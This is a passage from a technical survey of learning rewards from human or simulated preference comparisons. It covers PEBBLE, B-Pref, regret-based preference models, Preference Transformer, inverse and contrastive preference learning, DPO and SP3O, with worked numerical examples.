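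Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors, who did better than the script only in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to encourage promising behaviour. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Encouraging promising behaviour had seemed to help in Ant and Enduro in 2017, so the practice looks risky, helping only when the behaviour does lead to success.

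To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward might seem easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. They attribute this to timing, because the learned rewards matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, which supports the conclusion from 2017 that people should keep giving feedback throughout training.

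### PEBBLE: reusing experience while the reward changes

Good demonstrations are often too expensive to collect, so Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to do without them. They also wanted a learner that used experience more efficiently. The learners of 2017 were *on-policy*, meaning that they trained on what the current policy had just done and then discarded it. This wastes data but works well with a changing reward. An *off-policy* learner stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. It needs much less new experience, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes.

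PEBBLE works as follows:

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explores without a teacher. It receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, $r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$, where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ in the buffer.
2. The teacher compares clips from this varied experience, and the reward model trains on the answers. By default the system picks pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to one half.
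3. The updated reward model recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer.
4. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards variety in the actions, trains the policy until the next round of questions, when the cycle returns to step 2.

To see why the third step matters, suppose the first reward model gives a lunge a reward of 0.8, and after another hundred answers the model gives it −0.2. SAC moves its Q-values towards the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If half the stored lunges have the old reward and half the new one, the Q-value reflects an average reward of 0.3, which neither model would have assigned. The error then spreads to every state from which the agent can lunge. Relabelling gives every stored lunge a reward of −0.2 and requires no new labels or play. It also lets the agent learn the task from its initial exploration, which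 it recorded before the task had a reward.

Ibarz and colleagues had already solved this problem slightly differently. Their system computed rewards from the current reward model whenever it drew a batch, instead of storing them in the buffer. Both methods update only the reward. If other agents are learning in the same environment, the stored next state also depends on how they behaved at the time, and a new reward model cannot correct for that.

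On three simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, an updated version of the 2017 algorithm, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark. In an ablation on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, relabelling greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs also helped on Quadruped, but not on the two simpler tasks.

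The researchers then acted as teachers themselves. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, where the 2017 algorithm had used 900, though the two demonstrations were not a controlled comparison. The two-legged Walker learned to use both legs from 200 human comparisons, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg.

### Simulated teachers with human failings

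Most of these results come from a script that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect scripts. Their general teacher adds two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t^i,a_t^i),$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip, $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. The script can also discard a pair, call a tie or flip its answer. The benchmark changes one of these settings at a time.

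*B-Pref* reports the results mostly as graphs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives numbers for the same kinds of teacher. A score of 1 in the table means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Teacher | How it answers | PEBBLE, Cheetah-run, 1,000 labels | Preference PPO, Cheetah-run, 1,000 labels | PEBBLE, another test, 2,000 labels |
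|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher reward | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Skip | discards a pair if both clips are poor | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Equal | calls a tie if the rewards are close | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| Myopic | gives more weight to later steps ($\gamma=0.9$) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mistake | flips 10% of its answers | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Noisy | follows the formula with $\beta=1$ | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

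On Cheetah-run, the differences between teachers are small compared with the spread of about 0.18 around each PEBBLE score. In the other test, wrong answers reduced PEBBLE's performance by about 40%. This fits Lee and colleagues' overall finding that both algorithms cope fairly well with ties and skipped questions but often do badly when some labels are wrong. Short-sightedness lowers the scores in the table only slightly, even though with $\gamma=0.9$ the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half the weight.

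Lee and colleagues also found that on Quadruped, a teacher who called ties or skipped questions was more useful than the oracle. This is probably because the oracle must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which pushes the reward model to exaggerate a tiny difference. A tie gives some information about the size of the difference, since it means the two clips' reward sums should be close.

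The noisy teacher's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, so in theory they help to reveal the scale of the reward, but with one or two thousand labels they seem to do more harm than good. Lee and colleagues also tried softening each label from 1 to 0.95, which helped little when the teacher flipped 10% of the answers. They say this follows Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 correction changed the model's prediction rather than the label, so that a very surprising answer had almost no effect. With softened labels, such an answer keeps about 95% of its original effect, so the test doesn't show whether the 2017 correction works.

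Scripted teachers are good for measuring how many labels an algorithm needs and how a particular kind of error affects it. They answer instantly, so researchers can repeat each experiment ten times and compare the agent with a known reward. However, a script cannot show whether people can follow the clips (the problem with Qbert in 2017) or how long they need to answer, and its errors are only as realistic as the formula behind them. It also makes it easy to forget how much time the labels would take a person. *B-Pref* allows 10,000 or 20,000 questions for its robot-arm tasks, and at 3 to 5 seconds per answer, 10,000 questions would take 8 to 14 hours.

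### Extra labels, exploration and the choice of questions

Park, Seo and colleagues introduced SURF in 2022 to get more training data from the same answers. When the reward model is very confident about an unlabelled pair, SURF uses the prediction as a label, which risks turning confident errors into training data. It also cuts a few steps from the ends of labelled clips and keeps the original label, assuming the better clip is still better without them. Park and colleagues reported that PEBBLE needed fewer labels with these additions. Ibarz and colleagues had tried another semi-supervised method on Atari and found little benefit and less stable training, so the idea may work better on joint positions than on screen images.

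*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) explains that RUNE, also from 2022, uses disagreement between reward models to guide exploration. The 2017 algorithm used disagreement only to choose among clips it had already recorded. In RUNE, the agent earns a bonus for going where the models disagree, so it generates new kinds of clips. If three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the agent receives about 0.512. The bonus shrinks during training so that exploration does not interfere with the task indefinitely.

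QPA (2024) picks pairs at random from the current policy's recent behaviour, without using disagreement. *SENIOR* (2025) instead picks clips in which the robot moves noticeably and in different ways, so that a person can easily tell them apart. It also rewards the robot for exploring rarely visited states that the reward model rates highly. It reportedly beat five earlier methods on six robot-arm tasks with budgets of 250 to 1,000 labels, far fewer than in *B-Pref*, though the tasks also differ.

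Akrour, who co-wrote the algorithms of 2011 and 2012, returned to the problem with Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, a paper on the programme of the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. They argue that a single agent maximising a single learned reward soon produces similar clips, and the answers then only refine what the reward model already contains. PB² trains three agents on the same reward model. One simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable,

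$$r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(i\mid s),$$

where $q(i\mid s)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that agent $i$ produced state $s$. If the classifier can only guess among the three, the logarithm is −1.10, and if it recognises the agent with probability 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11. An agent gets the bonus only while its return is at least 90% of the first agent's, so it cannot become distinctive by doing the task badly. Each agent acts in its own copy of the environment, so they do not affect one another as the two robots on the desk do.

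In a simple navigation task with only four questions, PB² scored −211, PEBBLE −324 and QPA −406. With ten questions, QPA did slightly better than PB², scoring −112 against −127. These scores are averages of five runs that varied widely. On walking and running tasks with an error-free teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. PB² did better than QPA when the teacher answered at random whenever two returns differed by less than 10%. On Walker with this teacher, PB² reached about 750, QPA 400 and PEBBLE 350.

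This test suits PB², because the teacher makes errors only on similar clips, which PB² is designed to avoid. Driss and colleagues say they follow the Equal teacher from *B-Pref*, but that teacher would have called these pairs ties, and ties tend to help learning. A person who can't see a difference might choose wrongly or call a tie, so the size of PB²'s advantage probably depends on whether the interface offers a "tie" button.

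Driss and colleagues also tried a version without the bonus, in which each agent had its own reward model from an ensemble. It performed much like QPA, because the reward models had become almost identical. That similarity may also be why choosing questions by disagreement was so unreliable in 2017.

### Answers with more than one bit

Another approach lets the teacher give a richer answer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its algorithm, R4, draws one trajectory from each class and ranks them by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. For ratings (1, 2, 0) and predicted ranks (0, 2, 1), it is $(1+0+1)/3\approx0.67$. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

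Rating thirty trajectories and dividing them evenly among three classes gives 300 ordered pairs, whereas thirty comparisons give 30. However, each trajectory appears in twenty of those 300 pairs, so one careless rating affects all twenty. Raters also change their standards as the agent improves. R4 allows for this by dividing poor trajectories into finer classes early in training and merging those classes later.

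Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 matched or beat earlier rating and comparison methods on simulated robots. In their study with human raters, R4 beat the older rating-based method of White and colleagues, and participants reported a low mental workload. They also prove that with error-free ratings, R4's loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that put the classes in the right order. This guarantee is useful, but it also means that R4 does not use how far apart the classes are.

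Researchers have also continued to mix types of feedback since Ibarz and colleagues. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations for credit assignment. When fitting the reward, the algorithm gives more weight to the steps in a compared trajectory that most resemble an expert's. On eight Meta-world tasks with 100 or 200 comparisons, it outperformed five methods that learn from comparisons alone. Some of that advantage presumably comes from the demonstrations themselves, which the other five did not have.

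### Which gains hold up

PEBBLE's changes have the best record, since later algorithms keep them. PB², for example, still explores before the first question and trains its agents with SAC. Choosing questions cleverly has a weaker record. In the offline tests of *Search-Based Credit Assignment*, selecting questions by disagreement improved only marginally on a plain reward model. QPA, which Driss and colleagues regarded as the strongest existing method, picks its pairs at random from recent behaviour, so recency seems to matter more than a precise measure of uncertainty. RUNE's bonus did not do well in Driss and colleagues' small navigation tests either. RUNE averaged less than PEBBLE at six of the eight label budgets, although the spreads were wide.

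Such comparisons usually appear in papers that propose one of the competing methods, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) proposes no new learning algorithm. It tests PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and *RIME* (2024), which tries to detect and remove wrong labels. Researchers had mostly tested such filters with random errors. Li and colleagues instead made between 10% and 40% of the labels wrong in ways that depended on the clips, for example when two clips were similar or the robot's movements were violent. In most of these settings, a method with no filter did better than *RIME*.

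This is plausible, because a reward model can learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task. The wrong labels then agree with the model's predictions, and a filter may even discard correct labels. On Walker, however, errors linked to violent movement were easier to filter out than random ones.

Some of the simulated errors are also harsher than those of a confused person, who would guess between two clips they can't tell apart and be right about half the time. In one kind of error, Li and colleagues reverse every label on the pairs that the reward model is least able to separate. In another, the probability of a reversed label rises to 1 as two clips become identical. The experiments are good evidence that filters can fail when errors follow a pattern, but *RIME* would probably do better with ordinary human confusion than it did in these tests.

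## What a comparison expresses, and learning without a reward model

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that a teacher judges a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores where the clip begins and ends. Suppose a delivery van starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. In one clip the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that a teacher will choose either one with equal probability, even though most people would choose the clip in which the van gets closer.

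### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much worse the van did than it could have done from the same starting point. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return still achievable from state $s$. At the start of both clips this is −5. After two steps in the right direction it is −3, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. After two steps in the wrong direction it is −7, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The new model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each clip by its regret with the sign reversed, since less regret is better. A teacher who follows it picks the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})=0.982$.

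Regret can also be split by step. The *optimal advantage* of an action, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. A step towards the destination has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2 because the van loses one point for the step and another for undoing it.

When chance plays no part, the two models agree on clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The dispute therefore doesn't affect comparisons of whole runs from a fixed start, but it does affect comparisons of short clips from the middle of a run, such as those Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

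When chance does play a part, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision and ignore luck. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields $w$ or −10, a perfect teacher who judges by outcomes never reveals whether the gamble is worth taking. A perfect teacher who judges by regret does reveal it, preferring the gamble when $w=11$, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when $w=9$. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons from a teacher who judges by regret identify a reward function with the right set of optimal policies, whether or not the teacher makes errors. The clips with zero regret are exactly the optimal ones, so they rank highest and show which actions are best in each state. If adding a constant to every reward changes which actions are best, it now changes the ranking too.

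People might not prefer a losing bet even if it was a sensible one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training and interface design influence which they use.

### Evidence from a delivery game

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 points at the destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. It loses 1 point per step on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some cells also contain a coin (plus 1) or a roadblock (minus 1). Crowdworkers learned these rules, with the points translated into dollars, and drove the van for several episodes. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

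On answers held back from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with partial return, while guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to average probabilities of roughly 0.57 and 0.54, respectively, for the answer the person gave. The difference is small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3), which partial return alone cannot explain.

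The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and tested the resulting policies. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With more than about 180, both models always did, though the regret model was usually slightly better. Some of the comparisons were included only to help the partial-return model, and without them its policies did worse than driving at random.

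This is reasonable evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it comes from one small game whose participants knew the scoring rules. Teachers in real applications usually have no such rules. The result also fits the 2017 labels for Enduro, where the contractors favoured cars whose prospects had improved although their score had not.

The main objection to regret is that it assumes the teacher knows what the best behaviour is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of less expert teachers, and they designed a game in which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find. Somebody comparing two gaits of a six-legged robot may have no idea how well the robot could walk. Regret is also hard to compute because $V^*$ depends on the reward, which changes at every step of training. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded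 how much brick, how many coins and so on each would encounter. For any candidate reward, they could then calculate each policy's return immediately and use the highest as an estimate of $V^*$. This works for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, but it is harder to apply to a deep network.

### Steps that matter more than others

Partial return also gives every step in a clip the same weight. If the robot arm carries the coffee smoothly for a second and then spills it, a person will probably base the judgement on the spill. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the reward model to allow for this. Their score for a clip of $H$ steps is a weighted sum,

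$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ may depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. Both come from a transformer, the type of network used in language models. One part of it reads the clip in order and produces the rewards. An attention layer then compares every step with every other and produces the weights, which add up to 1.

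Suppose a steady clip has rewards (1, 1, 1) and the clip with the spill has rewards (2, 2, −1). Both sum to 3, so the ordinary model gives each clip a 0.50 probability of being preferred. If the network assigns weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to the second clip, its score is −0.4, while the steady clip scores 1 with any weights that sum to 1. The predicted probability of preferring the steady clip is then 0.80.

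Kim and colleagues tested the model on fixed datasets of behaviour, using labels from real people. They trained every agent with the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, and changed only the source of the reward. The scores below are averages over four datasets in each group and eight runs per dataset.

| Tasks | True reward | Ordinary reward model | Recurrent reward model | Preference Transformer |
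|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The recurrent model also retains information from earlier steps but does not use this attention layer to weight them, so memory alone does not explain the gain in the maze. However, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding that agents can do well on this family of datasets, which includes the maze and walking tasks, even with incorrect rewards. That might explain some of the high walking scores, but it is less of a concern in the maze, where the ordinary reward model did badly.

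The transformer performed less well on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* reports that it never succeeded at a sweeping task with either 100 or 200 labels, while an ordinary reward model succeeded in 40% of attempts with 100 labels and 23% with 200. With so few labels, the network may have too little information to learn both rewards and weights.

The same experiments give a clue to why ordinary reward models have trouble with credit assignment. Once the preferred clip's total is clearly ahead, the cross-entropy loss barely changes. In a task that involved closing a box, the ordinary model's predicted rewards were almost flat along the clip, with nothing to mark the steps that mattered. To give more weight to the steps that resemble an expert's, the proposed remedy finds the distance $d_t$ from each step to the most similar step of a demonstration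 and sets

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\tau}}.$$

With distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. With 100 labels, a single demonstration raised the success rate on the box task from 2% to 47%. But a spill looks nothing like what the expert did, so the formula gives it a low weight even if it decided the comparison. The method therefore seems better suited to recognising the steps that lead to success than to locating a mistake.

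### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that algorithms built on partial return work as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Training looks for a function whose sums over clips predict the teacher's choices. If those choices follow the sums of advantages, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, even though the algorithm treats it as a reward.

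The algorithm then uses this function as an agent's reward. The van gets 0 for every step towards the destination and −2 for every step away, instead of −1 for both. An agent that maximises the new reward still drives to the destination. The task is also easier, because the best action in every state earns 0 and all other actions earn less, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward.

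The trouble comes from approximation errors. Suppose that in a few neighbouring cells the learned function gives the best action +0.1 instead of 0. The van can then collect reward forever by driving in a circle, without delivering anything. If the function is slightly negative everywhere, the van tends to end the episode in any way it can. The 2023 study compared training an agent on the learned function with taking the action that the function scores highest. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the reward from the best available loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding zero-reward steps to the clips after the end of an episode reduced the bias but did not remove it completely.

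Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to the score of every action in a state doesn't change which one is highest. It also needs no reward function and no reinforcement learning after the comparisons have been fitted. Finding the highest-scoring action is easy in a small grid but hard for a robot with continuous movements or a language model with a vast number of possible answers, so other researchers looked for ways to write the loss directly in terms of something an agent can use.

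### Inverse preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, kept the partial-return assumption but removed the reward network. They point out that the usual procedure can train four networks: two critics that estimate Q-values, a policy, and a reward model whose errors spread to the other three. Their method uses the Bellman equation, which says that the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

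$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the other quantities,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')].$$

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function and vice versa, so learning both is redundant. Hejna and Sadigh write the reward in terms of the Q-function and substitute that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss then contains only Q-values and values derived from them, and training adjusts the Q-function until the rewards it implies explain the teacher's choices.

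In the van example, with no discounting, a step towards the destination has a Q-value of −5 and leads to a state with a value of −4, so the substitution gives an implied reward of −1. A step away has a Q-value of −7 and leads to a state with a value of −6, so its implied reward is also −1. These rewards are correct, but the method still treats the two clips as equally good, which was the original problem.

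The value $V$ has to belong to the best policy, which nobody knows at the start. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting the Q-function to the comparisons and improving its estimate of $V$ with an ordinary off-policy update, so it still involves reinforcement learning. Comparisons also cannot determine a constant added to every reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 5 to every reward raises every Q-value in a continuing task by 500. Without a restriction, the Q-values can keep rising and training may never settle. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards, which keeps those rewards near zero and makes the solution unique. They prove that the algorithm then converges to the best policy for the penalised reward, provided that the off-policy method it relies on converges.

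They report results comparable to those of *Preference Transformer* on offline benchmarks with human labels, with fewer parameters and less variation between runs. The later Meta-world tests are less favourable. With 100 labels, inverse preference learning beat an ordinary reward model on only one task out of eight. With 200 labels, it was ahead on four, mostly by small margins, but far behind on two others. It opened a drawer in 53% of attempts and pulled a lever in 36%, compared with 95% for the reward model on both tasks. Those tests are not neutral, because they come from the developers of a rival method, but they suggest that removing the reward network does not reliably improve performance. Researchers have nevertheless extended the idea to teams of agents.

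### Contrastive preference learning

Starting from regret instead of partial return, one can remove the Q-function as well. This is the idea of *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), a project that Hejna led and to which both Knox and Sadigh contributed. It relies on a common variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent maximises its return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. In this variant, the best policy has a known form. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the value of a state is

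$$V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Dividing by the sum to make the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The advantage of an action is simply the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, times $\alpha$. Since the regret model scores a clip by its summed advantages, it becomes

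$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_1-L_2)}},\qquad L_i=\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i).$$

The policy is the only remaining unknown. Training adjusts it until the actions in preferred clips are sufficiently more probable than those in rejected clips. This is an ordinary classification problem, and solving it requires no reward model, value estimates or further interaction with the environment.

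To return to the van, suppose that its only options are to step towards the destination or away from it, and that $\alpha=1$. A policy that steps towards the destination with probability 0.881 gives that step an advantage of $\ln 0.881=-0.127$ and a step away $\ln 0.119=-2.127$. The difference is 2 per step and 4 for the clip, so the policy predicts the teacher's choice with the same probability of 0.982 as before. (The better step now has an advantage slightly below 0 because the entropy term keeps the van from being certain.)

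Only the ratio of the probabilities matters in this formula. If the van had a third option, such as driving into a field of sheep, a policy with probabilities of 0.0881 and 0.0119 for the two original steps would explain the comparison just as well, but would drive into the field nine times out of ten. Clips that nobody has compared do not constrain the policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* therefore includes a conservative regulariser to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. The method also has the main weakness of the regret model, because its derivation depends on a teacher who can tell how far each action falls short of the best one.

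### Direct preference optimisation and the reference policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses a similar substitution for problems with a single step. In a language model, the state is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete answer $y$, and the teacher compares two answers to the same prompt. Training starts from an existing model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the aim is to improve its answers without changing it more than necessary. The objective is therefore the expected reward minus a penalty,

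$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

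For instance, let the reference policy give two answers with equal probability, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let $\beta=0.5$. Always giving the better answer earns 1, but the penalty is $0.5\times\ln 2=0.35$, which leaves 0.65. Giving it with probability 0.881 earns less, but the penalty is only 0.16, which leaves 0.72. This is the best possible compromise. In general the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

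where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can calculate it. But it depends only on the prompt, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the term cancels. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss for a comparison is

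$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Hejna and Sadigh note that inverse preference learning reduces to the same method when there is only one step. The method also has the form of contrastive preference learning with one-step clips, except that it measures each probability relative to the reference policy.

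The cancellation is harder to achieve over many steps. If the environment is deterministic, the rewards of a run add up to the sum of the advantages plus the value of the first state, minus the value of the last. Those two values drop out of a comparison only if both runs start in the same state and both reach the end. If the environment is partly random, chance adds a further term unrelated to the policy's choices. Partial return and regret agree under the same conditions, which hold for two answers to one prompt but would fail for clips of two robots filmed at different moments.

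In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) also mention that DPO tends to produce policies with little variety. This happens because the loss keeps decreasing as $\Delta$ grows. If the data contain only one judgement on a pair of answers, they don't indicate how large the difference should be, and training can push the probability of the rejected answer towards zero despite the intended penalty. Repeated judgements in which the teacher sometimes prefers the other answer would limit this, but most datasets contain only one or a few judgements per pair.

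The regret model also helps explain the older way of training language models with a reward model. Developers usually treat each answer as a one-step problem, even within a longer conversation, which ignores everything that follows. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. According to the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the later consequences. The calculations are identical either way, so we cannot tell from the success of these models which interpretation is right.

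### SP3O: judging by where the agent is heading

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, look for a method without a reward model that allows for chance and for clips from different starting states. Their view of the teacher lies between partial return and regret. They assume that somebody watching a clip adds up the rewards and then estimates how the agent they are watching will do afterwards:

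$$\text{score}(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the teacher's estimate, with limited error, of the Q-value of the last step under the agent's current policy. The teacher needs to know how this agent tends to behave, which they can partly learn from the clips, but not the best possible behaviour. If the van drives straight to its destination after each clip, the undiscounted totals for the two clips are −5 and −9, so the difference is 4, the same as with regret.

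But the score doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, which matters when clips start in different places. A van that begins 5 steps from its destination and moves 2 steps away scores −9. A van that begins 20 steps away and moves 2 steps closer scores −20. A teacher who follows the SP3O model nearly always prefers the first van, which made two mistakes, while a teacher who judges by regret prefers the second. In the long run, lucky starts average out and shouldn't bias the learning, but they add noise. People may not judge as the SP3O model assumes. In the delivery game they responded to improvement in the van's prospects, and Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to disregard the starting situation.

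Each round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. The current policy, which becomes the reference policy for the round, records several runs. The algorithm cuts them into clips of equal length and pairs the clips at random.
2. A teacher, or a panel of them, judges each pair many times. The algorithm converts the share of votes into a difference in score by inverting the logistic function, so if 45 of 50 votes favour one clip, the difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.2$.
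3. The policy makes the actions in better clips more probable, in proportion to this difference. A clip counts for more if the updated policy is more likely to repeat its actions than the reference policy was.
4. After several updates the new policy becomes the reference policy, and the next round begins.

To keep each update small, SP3O limits the ratios between new and old probabilities to a range around 1. Assmus and colleagues also tried a KL penalty instead. The penalty did worse on two robot tasks and about equally well on the third.

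They prove that when the reference policy equals the current one, clips give the same direction of improvement as complete runs, because the final Q-value stands in for the part of the run that the teacher doesn't see. The best clip length $L$ is a compromise between two terms in their bound on the error. One grows with $\sqrt{L/N}$, where $N$ is the total number of steps the teacher watches, because longer clips mean fewer of them. The other is the teacher's error about the future multiplied by $\gamma^{L-1}$, which shrinks as clips get longer. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.96 for clips of 5 steps and 0.61 for clips of 50. In an experiment with the simulated half-cheetah robot, the best length increased with the number of steps the teacher could watch.

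In the longest episodes on three simulated robots, SP3O at its best clip length outperformed three other methods without reward models, including an online form of DPO. Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, which gave SP3O three chances to outperform the others. The simulated teacher was also very well informed, because it used the actual remainder of each run as its estimate of the future. The tests show that the algorithm works if teachers judge according to the formula, but they provide no evidence that people do.

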